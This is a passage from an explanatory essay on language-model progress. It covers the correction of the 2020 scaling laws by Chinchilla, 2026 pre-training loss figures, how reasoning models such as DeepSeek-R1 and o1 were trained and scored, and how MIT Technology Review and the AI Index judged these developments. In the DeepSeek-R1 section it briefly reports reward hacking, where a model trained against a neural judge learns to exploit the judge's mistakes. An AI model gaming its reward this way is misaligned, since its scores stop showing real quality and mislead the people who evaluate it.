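| 100 times the compute, 2020 rule | 37 billion | 69 billion | 2 |
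| 100 times the compute, 2022 rule | 13 billion | 200 billion | 15 |

Hoffmann and colleagues tested their rule by training a model called Chinchilla with the same compute budget as Gopher, DeepMind's own 280-billion-weight model. Chinchilla was a quarter of Gopher's size and was trained on more than four times as much data. It beat Gopher, GPT-3 and the 530-billion-weight Megatron-Turing NLG across a wide range of tests. On MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, it scored 67.5%, more than 7 points above Gopher.

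### Why the 2020 advice was wrong

Hoffmann and colleagues mainly blamed the learning rate, which developers usually lower gradually during training. A model does best if the rate reaches its lowest point just as training ends. Kaplan and colleagues had mostly used one schedule, about 130 billion tokens long, and estimated the results of shorter training from the loss partway through. The learning rate was still high at that point, so short runs looked worse than they would have with schedules matched to their length. The DeepMind team also noted that many of OpenAI's models had fewer than 100 million weights, while most of its own had more than 500 million.

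Two papers from 2024 explained the gap differently. In *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, Tim Pearce and Jinyeop Song attributed much of it to OpenAI's omission of embeddings from its parameter counts, combined with the small scale of its experiments. The model sizes in the 2020 paper show how this could happen. A model with 2 layers and a width of 128 has about 0.4 million weights by OpenAI's count, but its embeddings add another 6.6 million. For the 48-layer GPT-2 design, the embeddings add only about 5%. The larger model is therefore about 3,700 times the size of the smaller one by OpenAI's count, but about 220 times with the embeddings included.

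Porian and colleagues, in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, reproduced the 2020 result and then removed its errors one at a time. They found three causes. The first was that the computation in the model's last layer hadn't been counted, a problem closely related to the missing embeddings. The second was the warm-up, the period at the start of training when the learning rate rises. OpenAI's lasted 3,000 steps, or about 1.6 billion tokens, which is a large part of a short run. The third was that the best training settings change with the size of the model. After correcting for these, they got DeepMind's answer, and they found that lowering the learning rate on a carefully matched schedule wasn't essential. DeepMind therefore seems to have been right about the rule but at least partly wrong about why OpenAI's rule failed.

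All of these errors distorted the smallest runs most. They made the best model for a small budget look smaller than it was, so the best size appeared to grow faster with budget than it did. This did little harm within the range OpenAI tested, but GPT-3 was more than a hundred times bigger than any model in that range.

### What the mistake cost

Hoffmann and colleagues listed the leading models of the time, and most had seen about 300 billion tokens, whatever their size:

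| Model | Developer | Weights (billions) | Tokens (billions) | Tokens per weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA | Google | 137 | 168 | 1.2 |
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | 175 | 300 | 1.7 |
| Jurassic-1 | AI21 Labs | 178 | 300 | 1.7 |
| Gopher | DeepMind | 280 | 300 | 1.1 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | Microsoft and NVIDIA | 530 | 270 | 0.5 |
| Chinchilla | DeepMind | 70 | 1,400 | 20 |

For about two years, some of the best-funded laboratories built models that were several times too big. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the corrected rule was worth a factor of 3.7 in compute at 2023 budgets, which gives a rough measure of how much compute was wasted in training. The oversized models also took more compute to use. The compute a model needs to produce each word is roughly proportional to its number of weights, so Gopher needed about four times as much as the better model DeepMind could have trained instead.

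This pattern is also the best evidence that those laboratories acted on the 2020 result. Several teams that independently decided to build larger models would be unlikely to all train them on too little data in the same way. Hoffmann and colleagues attribute the pattern to both the 2020 paper's advice and the example of GPT-3. We can't distinguish these influences from the table, since a laboratory that copied GPT-3's training setup would have repeated the error without reading the paper.

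The 2020 paper gave bad advice about how to divide a compute budget, but DeepMind's results supported its larger claim that loss falls predictably with compute. DeepMind relied on that claim to choose Chinchilla's size. The scaling laws were clearly consequential, though the bad advice also led to a lot of wasted computation.

Developers have since moved away from the 2022 rule too, in the opposite direction from GPT-3. The rule gives the lowest loss for a given training budget, but a company that serves a model to millions of people also has to pay for running it. A smaller model trained for much longer can be cheaper overall. Leading models now train on up to 100 times as much data as the rule recommends for their size, according to *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026).

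### Where scaling stands in 2026

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist published the pre-training loss of the company's models, which outsiders had wanted to see for years. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, where the figures appeared, Pachocki (2026) argued that developers should use this measure to compare their progress and set shared safety standards. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss, and corresponds roughly to the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between.

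OpenAI tested 13 models since GPT-3.5 on a fixed sample of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR by Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), found that loss on this sample fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026. Since February 2026 it has been falling by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. Raschka (2026) took the figures as support for the view in his title, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*.

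They support it, at least for OpenAI, but the faster trend covers less than a year of one company's models on one company's code. These curves also plot loss against time, whereas the 2020 curves plotted it against compute. Loss could have fallen faster because OpenAI spent more, found better methods or had better data, and the dates alone can't show which.

Jared Kaplan, now chief science officer at Anthropic, replied in December with the company's own loss curve. Kaplan (2026) wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in what models can do. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that were then the most capable in the world, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. But 10^26 is still about 300 times GPT-3's total, and he called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.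 He added that outside estimates of Anthropic's training compute have typically been too high.

A co-leader of the scaling research can play down compute without contradicting its results, because the 2020 formulas describe how much extra compute improves a model when the method stays the same. Better methods reduce a model's error at every level of compute, so a laboratory can improve its models a great deal without spending more on training them.

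Kaplan also pointed out that pre-training loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage that produces reasoning models. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), three successive Claude Sonnet models had almost the same loss, the measure used in 2020, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's version of the ECI.

"Algorithmic progress" may be a misleading name. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that much of it could be better data, with most of the rest coming from a few innovations, like the transformer, that help more at larger scales. Patel and Han tested the claim about data. They took a published recipe for building a model and a public collection of training text from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained the combinations from scratch, and scored the results on ten fairly easy benchmarks.

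At 10^19 operations, moving from the 2019 text to the 2025 text was worth 12 times the compute, and moving from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 one was worth 3.7 times. The 2019 recipe was GPT-2, already a transformer, so the comparison leaves out the switch to transformers, the biggest single gain in Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction. The two improvements also overlapped, so making both changes at once was worth only about 15 times the compute over the six years, or 1.57 times a year, compared with about 44 times if the separate gains are multiplied.

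The 2019 collection held only about 9 billion tokens, from pages that Reddit users had liked. The later collections draw on scrapes of the whole web, filtered by programs that predict which pages will improve a model. The 2020 and 2022 formulas include the number of tokens but not their quality. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues wrote that "big models may be more important than big data". DeepMind's correction showed that they had undervalued the amount of data, and this experiment suggests that its quality also matters a lot.

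How much it matters for the largest models is uncertain. The biggest runs in the experiment used about a thirty-thousandth of GPT-3's compute, and Patel and Han suspect that careful filtering helps small models most, because they have little capacity to spare for low-quality data. They also think that measuring compute savings understates the value of work on model design, much of which went into keeping training stable and affordable as models grew. Such improvements hardly show up at 10^19 operations, because almost nothing goes wrong in training at that scale.

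## How did reasoning models arrive in 2024, and how large was the shift?

The scaling laws of 2020 dealt with pre-training, but reasoning models get much of their skill from the reinforcement learning that follows it. OpenAI released the first ones, o1-preview and o1-mini, on 12 September 2024, but described their training only in outline. The Chinese company DeepSeek published a much fuller account four months later.

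### Training on problems with checkable answers

Developers had used reinforcement learning on chatbots for years before o1, mainly to make them more helpful. People compared pairs of answers, a second model learned to predict which answer they would prefer, and the chatbot learned to write answers that the second model scored highly. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that some problems allow a more reliable reward because a program can check the answer.

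Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, described two models trained this way. For the simpler one, R1-Zero, they took DeepSeek's existing pre-trained model and applied reinforcement learning directly, without first training it on worked solutions. For each question, the procedure was:

1. The model receives the question, with an instruction to write out its reasoning and then its answer in separately marked parts.
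2. It writes 16 attempts. It picks each word at random according to its own probabilities, so the attempts differ.
3. A program rewards each attempt for a correct answer and for keeping to the format.
4. The program compares each attempt's reward with the average for the group.
5. The training algorithm adjusts the model's weights so that attempts with above-average rewards become more probable and the rest become less probable.

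Each training step covered 32 questions. The team ran 10,400 steps, which comes to about 5.3 million attempts.

The comparison in step 4 produces a number called the advantage:

*A* = (*r* − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose the model makes eight attempts at a problem and gets two right, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean reward is 0.25. The standard deviation, which measures how spread out the rewards are, is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each correct attempt gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433 ≈ 1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25/0.433 ≈ −0.58. The algorithm then raises the probability of each word in the two correct attempts and lowers it for each word in the other six.

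A success counts for more when the problem is harder for the model. If only one attempt in eight were correct, its advantage would be 2.65, whereas if seven were correct, each would have an advantage of 0.38. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from that problem, so the method needs problems that the model solves some of the time.

It also assigns credit crudely. A correct attempt may include a mistake that the model later fixed, and the algorithm reinforces the mistake along with everything else. Over millions of attempts, habits that tend to produce right answers should still prevail.

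Two other terms in the full formula stop the model from changing too much at once. One limits the benefit of making a good attempt more probable than it was when the model wrote it. The other slightly penalises drifting from a reference copy of the model, which the team replaced every 400 steps. PPO, an older algorithm, needs a second network, usually about as big as the model, to predict how well an attempt will turn out. DeepSeek's algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), uses the group's average score instead, which saves a lot of memory and computation.

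Guo and colleagues did not use neural networks to score answers to reasoning problems because they had found that a model trained long enough against a neural judge learns to exploit the judge's mistakes, a problem known as reward hacking.

On the 2024 AIME, a difficult American mathematics exam for high-school students, R1-Zero's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Taking the most common answer from several attempts raised it to 86.7%. The model's answers grew steadily longer, although the reward did not depend on length. It checked its work more often and tried alternative approaches, and its use of the word "wait" suddenly increased at one point in training.

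R1-Zero was hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese and English in one answer. For the finished model, R1, the team added thousands of examples of readable reasoning, more conventional training, and a second stage of reinforcement learning that also covered helpfulness and safety. R1 scored 79.8% on the same exam, barely more than R1-Zero, but it was far better at following instructions.

The method helped less where answers are hard to check. The team had no reliable automatic way to score writing, so for such tasks it relied on human-made examples and only a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning. R1 also improved little on DeepSeek's ordinary model in software engineering, because the tests ran too slowly for large-scale training.

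### A second way to spend compute

A transformer does roughly the same amount of arithmetic for each token it writes, however hard the problem is. If it has to answer immediately, that amount is all it can use. If it writes out intermediate steps first, it does more arithmetic in total, and self-attention lets it use its earlier results. An answer of 10,000 tokens takes at least ten times as much computation as one of 1,000.

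Users had known for a couple of years that asking a model to think step by step improved its answers. Reinforcement learning makes long reasoning more useful because it strengthens the kinds of checking and backtracking that lead to correct answers.

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the technical post that accompanied o1, includes two graphs showing that accuracy on the AIME rises with the compute used for reinforcement learning and with the compute the finished model uses on each answer. Both graphs have logarithmic axes, so a steady gain in accuracy requires repeatedly multiplying the compute, much as in the 2020 scaling laws.

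On the day of o1's release, OpenAI researcher Noam Brown wrote that the model thought for seconds but that the company wanted future versions to think for hours, days or even weeks. In the post, reproduced in *o1* (2024), he accepted that answers would cost more and asked what people would pay for a new cancer drug.

A model can also use more compute at answer time by making many attempts at a problem. On the 2024 AIME, o1 scored 74% with one attempt per problem, 83% with the most common answer from 64 attempts, and 93% when a learned scoring function chose among 1,000. A model's test score is now hard to interpret without knowing how much computation it used.

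### What OpenAI claimed and what it released

OpenAI said that o1 ranked in the 89th percentile in programming contests and would place among the top 500 students in the US on the AIME. It also said that o1 beat experts with PhDs on GPQA, a set of hard questions in physics, biology and chemistry. However, the model it released that day was o1-preview, an early version that did worse on most tests. The appendix to the technical post gives both sets of scores:

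| Test | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, one attempt | 9.3% | 44.6% | 74.4% |
| Codeforces programming contests, percentile | 11 | 62 | 89 |
| GPQA, one attempt | 50.6% | 73.3% | 77.3% |
| MATH, one attempt | 60.3% | 85.5% | 94.8% |
| MMLU, one attempt | 88.0% | 92.3% | 90.8% |

The headline figures also relied on different numbers of attempts. OpenAI's (2024) product announcement compared GPT-4o's 13% with the new model's 83% on a qualifying exam for the International Mathematical Olympiad. These figures match the AIME scores for a majority vote among 64 attempts, but the announcement didn't mention the voting. The claim about the top 500 students relied on choosing from 1,000 attempts. With one attempt each, the scores were 9% and 74%, so the improvement was very large either way.

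Outside tests of o1-preview had more mixed results. Epoch AI's results page, *o1-preview*, lists a score of 31% on a mock version of the AIME, compared with 6% for GPT-4o, but only 50% on GPQA, where GPT-4o scored 49%. OpenAI reported 73% for o1-preview on GPQA, and it isn't clear why its figure is so much higher.

OpenAI's announcement of o1 called it "a new level of AI capability" and explained the name as "resetting the counter back to 1". But OpenAI was fairly modest about the product, saying that GPT-4o would be more capable for many common uses in the near term. o1 couldn't browse the web or read uploaded files, and paying customers could send it only 30 messages a week. In OpenAI's own comparisons, people strongly preferred its answers for mathematics, coding and data analysis, but not for some language tasks.

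OpenAI showed users a summary of the model's reasoning and hid the full text, giving competitive advantage as one of its reasons.

### Who noticed

o1's release got far more attention than the transformer paper or the scaling laws had. Fortune (2024) covered it that day, presenting it as a new product from a company trying to raise billions of dollars, and noted that Anthropic and Google were also promoting their models' reasoning skills. TechSpot warned that benchmarks can be unreliable and reported that o1 could count the r's in "strawberry", which chatbots had famously got wrong.

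Some people did call o1 a new paradigm. Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, used the phrase in a statement to Wired quoted in DailyAI's *OpenAI debuts the “o1” series, pushing the boundaries of AI reasoning* (2024), though she was not a neutral observer. ARC Prize, which runs a competition based on visual puzzles, asked whether o1 was a new paradigm on the way to artificial general intelligence, or AI that can match people across most tasks. o1 scored only modestly on ARC Prize's puzzles.

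Specialists responded within minutes. On a chat site for researchers working on machine-checked proofs, van Doorn (2024), in *OpenAI "Learning to Reason with LLMs"*, linked to the technical post, and a colleague replied four minutes later that it was "all over twitter". Another colleague, Jason Rute, thought the method was very similar to ones that already worked for proving theorems. The programmer Willison (2024), in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, wrote that o1 was not a simple step up from GPT-4o and involved major trade-offs between cost and performance.

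People concerned with AI safety also saw the release as significant. *OpenAI o1*, a forum post about it, quoted METR's statement that it could not confidently put an upper limit on the models' capabilities in the time it had. The Center for AI Policy's *OpenAI Unhobbles o1, Epitomizing the Relentless Pace of AI Progress* (2024) described o1 as part of a wave of ongoing breakthroughs and urged Congress to pass safety legislation. "Unhobbles" refers to a term coined by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who had predicted in June 2024 that giving chatbots time to think would remove one of the main things holding them back.

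Rival laboratories soon released reasoning models too. According to release dates collected by Epoch AI, DeepSeek-R1 came out on 20 January 2025, a "thinking" version of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash the next day, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 24 February. Some of this work had probably started before o1 came out, because the gaps were so short. DeepSeek drew a much louder public reaction that January than o1 had.

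Of the three main cases, o1 is the weakest example of a development that nobody hailed as a turning point. OpenAI and people in the field were the main users of the word "paradigm", while general coverage tended to treat the release as a product launch. This comparison rests on a handful of articles, too few to show how common stronger language was.

### How much faster progress became

Using data from 1 September 2026, Epoch AI found that the record score on its capabilities index (ECI) has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models from March 2023 to February 2025. Each figure is the slope of a straight line fitted to the models that set records on release, 13 with reasoning and 10 without.

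The reasoning line also started higher than the non-reasoning line. On the day o1-preview was released, the two lines were at 137.3 and 132.6. The 4.7-point difference equals about nine months of progress at the old rate.

Extending both lines to late August 2026 puts the non-reasoning line at about 145, some 20 points below the other. The gap is weak evidence of how AI would have progressed without reasoning models, because laboratories would have put the same money and talent into something else. Epoch AI also classified models partly by date, counting everything after GPT-4.5 in February 2025 as a reasoning model. Its comparison therefore can't separate the effect of reasoning from that of other changes in 2025, such as better data or bigger budgets.

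Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) took a more careful approach to the same question, with four measures:

- the ECI
- METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time
- an index built from several mathematics tests
- WeirdML, in which models write code for unusual machine-learning problems

The researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of each record, from a straight line to a curve that reaches infinity on a fixed date. They then checked how well each curve predicted later models, added one more observation to the early part, and repeated the test. They judged the curves mainly by their error over the following six months. This design penalises flexible curves that match the past very well but forecast badly.

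Progress had clearly sped up on the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. Across the three, the best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for all other models. The line for reasoning models started with a one-time jump and then rose about two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves also did well on individual measures, so the evidence that progress sped up is stronger than the evidence for any particular curve.

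Progress on WeirdML did not speed up, and a single straight line predicted it best. Models taking this test get five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a kind of setting that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on. But the record includes only about a year of models from before o1, so a modest change could easily go undetected.

The measures that accelerated are concentrated in mathematics and programming, and Epoch AI warned that progress may not have sped up as much on harder-to-check tasks. We would expect this pattern if reinforcement learning caused the acceleration, since the method needs checkable answers. The pattern also means that 14 points a year probably overstates the change for work such as writing or management.

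### Why one analysis dates the break to April 2024

An earlier Epoch AI analysis, using scores up to December 2025, suggests that progress accelerated before the release of o1, its supposed cause. Progress on the ECI went from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year at a break around 8 April 2024, five months before o1 came out. The 90% interval for the break runs from March 2023 to 19 August 2024, which is still before the release. For METR's time horizons, the break came in October 2024.

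Much of this discrepancy probably comes from the method. The analysis used two straight lines that had to meet at the break, so it couldn't represent a sudden jump. If progress jumps and then continues faster, the steeper line has to start before the jump to reach the high scores after it.

The later figures show how large this effect could be. In Epoch AI's September 2026 data, the reasoning line is 4.7 points higher than the non-reasoning line on the day of o1-preview's release. It is also steeper by 7.8 points a year (14.2 minus 6.4). Going back in time, the lines therefore meet after

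4.7 / 7.8 ≈ 0.6 years

or in early February 2024. No company had released a reasoning model by then, so a break several months before o1 is quite compatible with o1 having started the faster trend.

The earlier data may also have dated one important score too early. They list Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro once, with a score of 132.3 and a date of May 2024. The 2026 data list two versions, one from May with 127.2 and one from September with 132.7. If the earlier entry combined the September score with the May date, it would have made the break appear earlier.

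Part of the early acceleration could still be real. Among non-reasoning models alone, the record rose about 3 points a year from March 2023 (126.2) to June 2024 (130.0), then about 11 points a year to February 2025 (137.6). These are only a few models with uncertain scores (GPT-4's 90% interval runs from 121 to 130), but they suggest that ordinary models were improving faster too. Some may have benefited indirectly from reasoning models. Epoch AI notes that DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3, which counts as a non-reasoning model, partly on the output of an early version of R1.

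Progress seems to have accelerated in 2024, and reasoning models are the best single explanation. The records are too sparse to date the change to a particular month or to attribute it entirely to reasoning models.

### A tenfold gain in compute

In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that early reasoning models had a compute-equivalent gain of about 10. It fitted an S-shaped curve relating the pre-training compute of OpenAI's GPT models to their scores on the GPQA test, and calculated that GPT-4o would have needed about 9 times as much compute to match o1. A comparison of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave broadly similar results, and the estimates overall ranged from 1 to 100.

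The reasoning models probably took less than 20% more compute to train than their ordinary counterparts. Because Claude 3.7 Sonnet can answer with or without extended thinking, the researchers could separate the gain from training from the gain from longer thinking. Each contributed a factor of about 3.

The estimate is very rough. Companies don't usually disclose which ordinary model a reasoning model started from, so the researchers had to guess which models to pair. They also ignored other improvements in training methods, which may have made the gain look smaller than it was. Reasoning models also take more compute to run, which offsets some of the saving in training. Extended thinking made Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 10 to 20 times as many tokens.

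Epoch AI thought the gain was plausibly larger than the transformer's, at least on these tests. This is true if the transformer's gain was 7.2, as Ho and colleagues estimated, but not if it was 77 or more, as Gundlach and colleagues found. The gains were also measured on different tasks, general text prediction for the transformer and difficult exam questions for reasoning.

Reasoning helped on most of the benchmarks Epoch AI examined, but about a tenth showed essentially no improvement. It made little difference to creative writing or to guessing where a photograph was taken.

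### Did the training create new ability?

Guo and colleagues believed that their pre-trained model already had substantial potential for reasoning, and that reinforcement learning brought it out. The model's pre-training text included a lot of mathematics and code, as well as some web pages containing answers written by OpenAI's models. If the ability was already there, reinforcement learning may only have made it easier to use.

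Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem. They measured pass@*k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. A model with a 2% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has about a 99% chance (1 − 0.98^256) of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. With a large *k*, the measure therefore shows which problems a model can solve at all.

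Reasoning models solved more problems when *k*, the number of attempts, was small, but the original models solved more when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of science and mathematics problems, an original model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version at *k* = 128. In another experiment, training raised accuracy on a single attempt from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the score at *k* = 256 steadily fell.

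An invented example shows how both can happen. Suppose a model solves problem A 30% of the time and problem B 2% of the time, and training changes these rates to 90% and 0%. Average accuracy on one attempt rises from 16% to 45%. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the original model almost always solves both, while the trained model solves only A.

Lucky guesses could have inflated the original models' scores, so the researchers read the reasoning for the hardest problems. The original model solved 25 of the hardest problems in a set of school mathematics questions, and for 24 of them it produced at least one valid line of reasoning. The researchers also found that the original model would have been quite likely to write the trained model's solutions itself. However, a small model that learned from R1's worked solutions solved problems that its original version couldn't.

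The results are strong evidence about the models tested, but those models were small and had little reinforcement learning compared with the leading ones. The researchers left open whether much more training could produce a model that beats the original however many attempts each is allowed.

Later experiments suggest that the answer depends on which problems are used for reinforcement learning. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025), Zhang, Neubig and Yue (a different Yue) built small models from scratch on artificial arithmetic problems, so they knew exactly what was in each model's training data. Pre-training covered problems with 2 to 10 operations, and reinforcement learning never improved pass@128 on problems in that range. But reinforcement learning on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the models could sometimes solve,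 also improved their performance on problems with 15 to 20, where they had scored almost zero.

This fits the formula for the advantage, since a model learns only from problems it sometimes solves and sometimes fails. It may also explain the disagreement. Yue and colleagues used standard mathematics and coding tests, which resemble much of the pre-training text, whereas studies that found new abilities often used artificial tasks that models had rarely seen.

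Many of those studies concern whether a model can combine skills that it already has:

- Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, trained models to reach a target number by combining several given numbers. The models went on to solve puzzles with more numbers and with structures that were absent from their training.
- *OMEGA* (2025) reports much weaker results. Models became good at separate mathematical skills but mostly failed when a problem needed both, and they stayed near zero on problems that called for a new strategy.
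- In *Select and Improve* (2026), models that had already seen two-part problems learned to solve problems with three to five parts. Models that knew the individual skills but had never seen them combined didn't improve at all.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that improving the separate steps of a solution can itself create new abilities. This is plausible because the success rates of the steps multiply. A model that gets each of ten steps right 60% of the time solves the whole problem about 0.6% of the time. At 95% per step, it succeeds about 60% of the time. Whether this counts as a new ability or a more reliable old one depends largely on how "new ability" is defined.

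The visible change from reinforcement learning can be small. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, studied a model with 4 billion weights whose accuracy on AIME problems had risen from 10.0% to 19.3% with this training. They let the original model write the answers, but substituted the trained model's choice wherever the two models' preferred next tokens differed. These substitutions affected about 4% of tokens and recovered 90.5% of the gain. Forcing the original model to begin with "Alright", as the trained one did, was alone enough to recover 35%.

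The result supports the view that the model already had most of the ability before this training. But changing a single word can redirect everything that follows, and the experiment relied on the trained model to choose the right words. The mixture also solved 67.5% of the problems at least once in 256 attempts, compared with 61.4% for the trained model, which again suggests that training had narrowed what the model could do.

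*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, calls the dispute fundamental and unresolved. Yue and colleagues seem mostly right about small models on familiar problems. There is much less public evidence about the largest models, which get far more reinforcement learning on a wider range of tasks.

The answer affects how much credit pre-training deserves, but it barely affects whether reasoning models were consequential. If a model solves a problem only once in a thousand attempts, someone has to find the one good answer among 999 bad ones. Making that model succeed most of the time is a large gain in capability, even if every step was already possible.

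### What reasoning models could do by late 2026

When it came out, o1-preview ranked second of the 71 models that Epoch AI was tracking. By late 2026 it ranked 151st of 247.

| Measure | o1-preview | Best score by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ECI | 134 | 173 |
| METR time horizon | 20 minutes | 17 hours 25 minutes |
| Mock AIME | 31% | 100% |
| SimpleBench (everyday reasoning) | 42% | 95% |
| Cybench (computer security) | 10% | 93% |
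| WeirdML | 48% | 94% |

The time horizon grew about 50-fold in a little over two years. Even on WeirdML, which showed no acceleration, scores are close to the maximum. Newer models have also had better pre-training, so reasoning doesn't account for all of these gains.

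## What was celebrated instead, and how much did it change?

MIT Technology Review, a magazine owned by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has compiled an annual list of ten breakthrough technologies since 2001. Its editors choose the technologies before anyone knows how they will turn out, so the lists are free of hindsight. According to the introduction to *10 Breakthrough Technologies 2020* (2020), the editors avoid one-off tricks and overhyped gadgets and look for breakthroughs that will change how people live and work.

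### The breakthrough lists

Five of the lists came out within a year of a development that turned out to matter a great deal for language models:

| List | Recent development | Choices included |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Transformer (June 2017) | Duelling neural networks, Babel-fish earbuds, AI for everybody |
| 2019 | BERT (October 2018) | Smooth-talking AI assistants |
| 2020 | Scaling laws (January 2020) | Tiny AI, AI-discovered molecules |
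| 2021 | GPT-3 (May 2020) | GPT-3, multi-skilled AI, TikTok recommendation algorithms |
| 2025 | o1 (September 2024) | Small language models, generative AI search, robotaxis |

The 2018 editors chose Google's translating earbuds but left out the transformer, the company's new design for machine translation. According to Dezeen's *MIT predicts 10 breakthrough technologies of 2018* (2018), they chose the earbuds because near-real-time translation now worked for many languages and was easy to use, although they admitted that the earbuds were unreliable.

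"Duelling neural networks" are generative adversarial networks, a method from 2014. One network produces fake images, another tries to tell them from real ones, and both improve by competing. The editors thought this gave machines something like imagination and made them powerful tools for fakery. It was a sensible choice, but about three years later diffusion models overtook these networks at making images.

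MIT Technology Review let Bill Gates choose its 2019 list. The magazine recalled offering him a shortlist of 20, almost all of which he rejected. His list included AI assistants, whose improvement MIT Technology Review (2019) credited to advances in language processing. Those advances included the transformer and BERT, which the magazine's *Nvidia just made it easier to build smarter chatbots* names as recent progress in a difficult area.

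"Tiny AI", on the 2020 list, means shrinking models so that they run on a phone. The list came out on 26 February, about five weeks after the scaling-law preprint, in which Kaplan and colleagues found that using more data and computing power dependably improved a model. The list's entry describes researchers' use of ever more data and computing power as a problem, because it produces carbon emissions and limits speed and privacy, and describes smaller models as a welcome countertrend.

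The editors had probably made their choices before the preprint appeared, since the list was for a print issue. The growth in computing power was also public knowledge. AI Index's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2019* (2019) gives a doubling time of 3.4 months for the compute used in the largest training runs since 2012. People did not yet know that adding compute would keep improving results.

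Some people in the field would have drawn up a different list. In late 2019, Soumith Chintala, who created PyTorch, a popular programming tool for neural networks, said he didn't think there had been anything groundbreaking "since Transformer, basically" (VentureBeat, *Top minds in machine learning predict where AI is going in 2020*).

The 2021 list, published almost two years before ChatGPT, has the best AI prediction of the five. *MIT's eclectic list of '10 Breakthrough Technologies 2021'* (smart2zero, 2021) reported that the editors chose GPT-3 and called the latest language models a big step towards AI that can understand and interact with people. The list did not include the scaling laws behind GPT-3. Although the model's launch in May 2020 was quiet, it had some recognition outside the field within a year.

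In January 2025, four months after o1's release, MIT Technology Review (2025) announced a list that included small language models, which are cheaper and use less power than larger ones. None of the ten technologies BusinessDay names from the list is a reasoning model. Marketplace's *Why 2025 may be the year of small AI* connects the choice of small models with speculation that ever bigger models might not bring transformative gains. OpenAI had already shown that training models to reason was another way to make gains.

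Small models had improved. Phi-4, a Microsoft model with 14 billion weights released in December 2024, scores 131.0 on Epoch AI's capabilities index (ECI). The original GPT-4 scores 126.2, though the uncertainty ranges overlap. But the full version of o1, released five days after Phi-4, scores 142.7.

These lists come from one magazine and cover all of technology, including vaccines and batteries, so an omission is weak evidence that the editors thought a development unimportant. The choices do suggest that the AI developments that caught their attention were usually products, or abilities that a reader could picture.

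### The AI Index milestones

The AI Index, an annual collection of statistics from Stanford University, comes from people much closer to the research. Jack Clark of OpenAI was on its steering committee in 2018 and 2019. Both editions include a timeline of tasks on which AI had matched or beaten people, such as chess, the quiz show Jeopardy!, Go, poker and classifying skin cancer.

*The AI Index 2018 Annual Report* (Shoham, Perrault and colleagues, 2018) added two video games, prostate cancer grading, and a Microsoft system that translated Chinese news into English to its timeline. The 2019 timeline adds DeepMind's protein-structure program AlphaFold, its StarCraft II player AlphaStar, and the detection of diabetic eye disease. Neither timeline includes the transformer.

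The timelines could hardly have listed the transformer, because they record performances and the transformer is a method. But some of the systems they list used transformers. Microsoft built its translation system from them, and DeepMind put one into AlphaStar's network.

Both editions do mention the transformer elsewhere, under translation. In 2018 Barry Haddow of the University of Edinburgh told the AI Index that the best systems used it, but that it needed careful tuning. It appears in the 2019 chapter on technical performance as an example of next-generation translation technology, which companies were introducing first for the most popular language pairs.

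Specialists noticed that language AI was improving unusually fast. Sam Bowman of New York University told Shoham and colleagues that BERT had been a major topic in the corridors at a recent conference. His group had helped to create GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, in May 2018, and by June 2019 AI systems had passed the score of non-expert humans on it. A harder replacement came out in May 2019, and within five months a Google model scored 88.9 on it, about a point below people. Bowman said that researchers were solving hard tests nearly as fast as they could invent them, but emphasised that they hadn't solved language understanding.

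Yoav Shoham, who chaired the AI Index, was also cautious. He said in VentureBeat's *AI Index 2019 assesses global AI research, investment, and impact* (2019) that human-level understanding of language was still quite far off, because performance dropped sharply outside the narrow tasks used in tests. That was a fair description of the systems of 2019, and it also shows that experts who had all of this evidence did not see a turning point in it.

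### AlphaGo

AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol four games to one in Seoul in March 2016. Go has far too many possible games for a computer to check them all, so DeepMind designed AlphaGo to search the most promising lines of play, using one neural network to suggest moves and another to estimate who was winning. The networks learned first from human games and then from games that AlphaGo played against itself.

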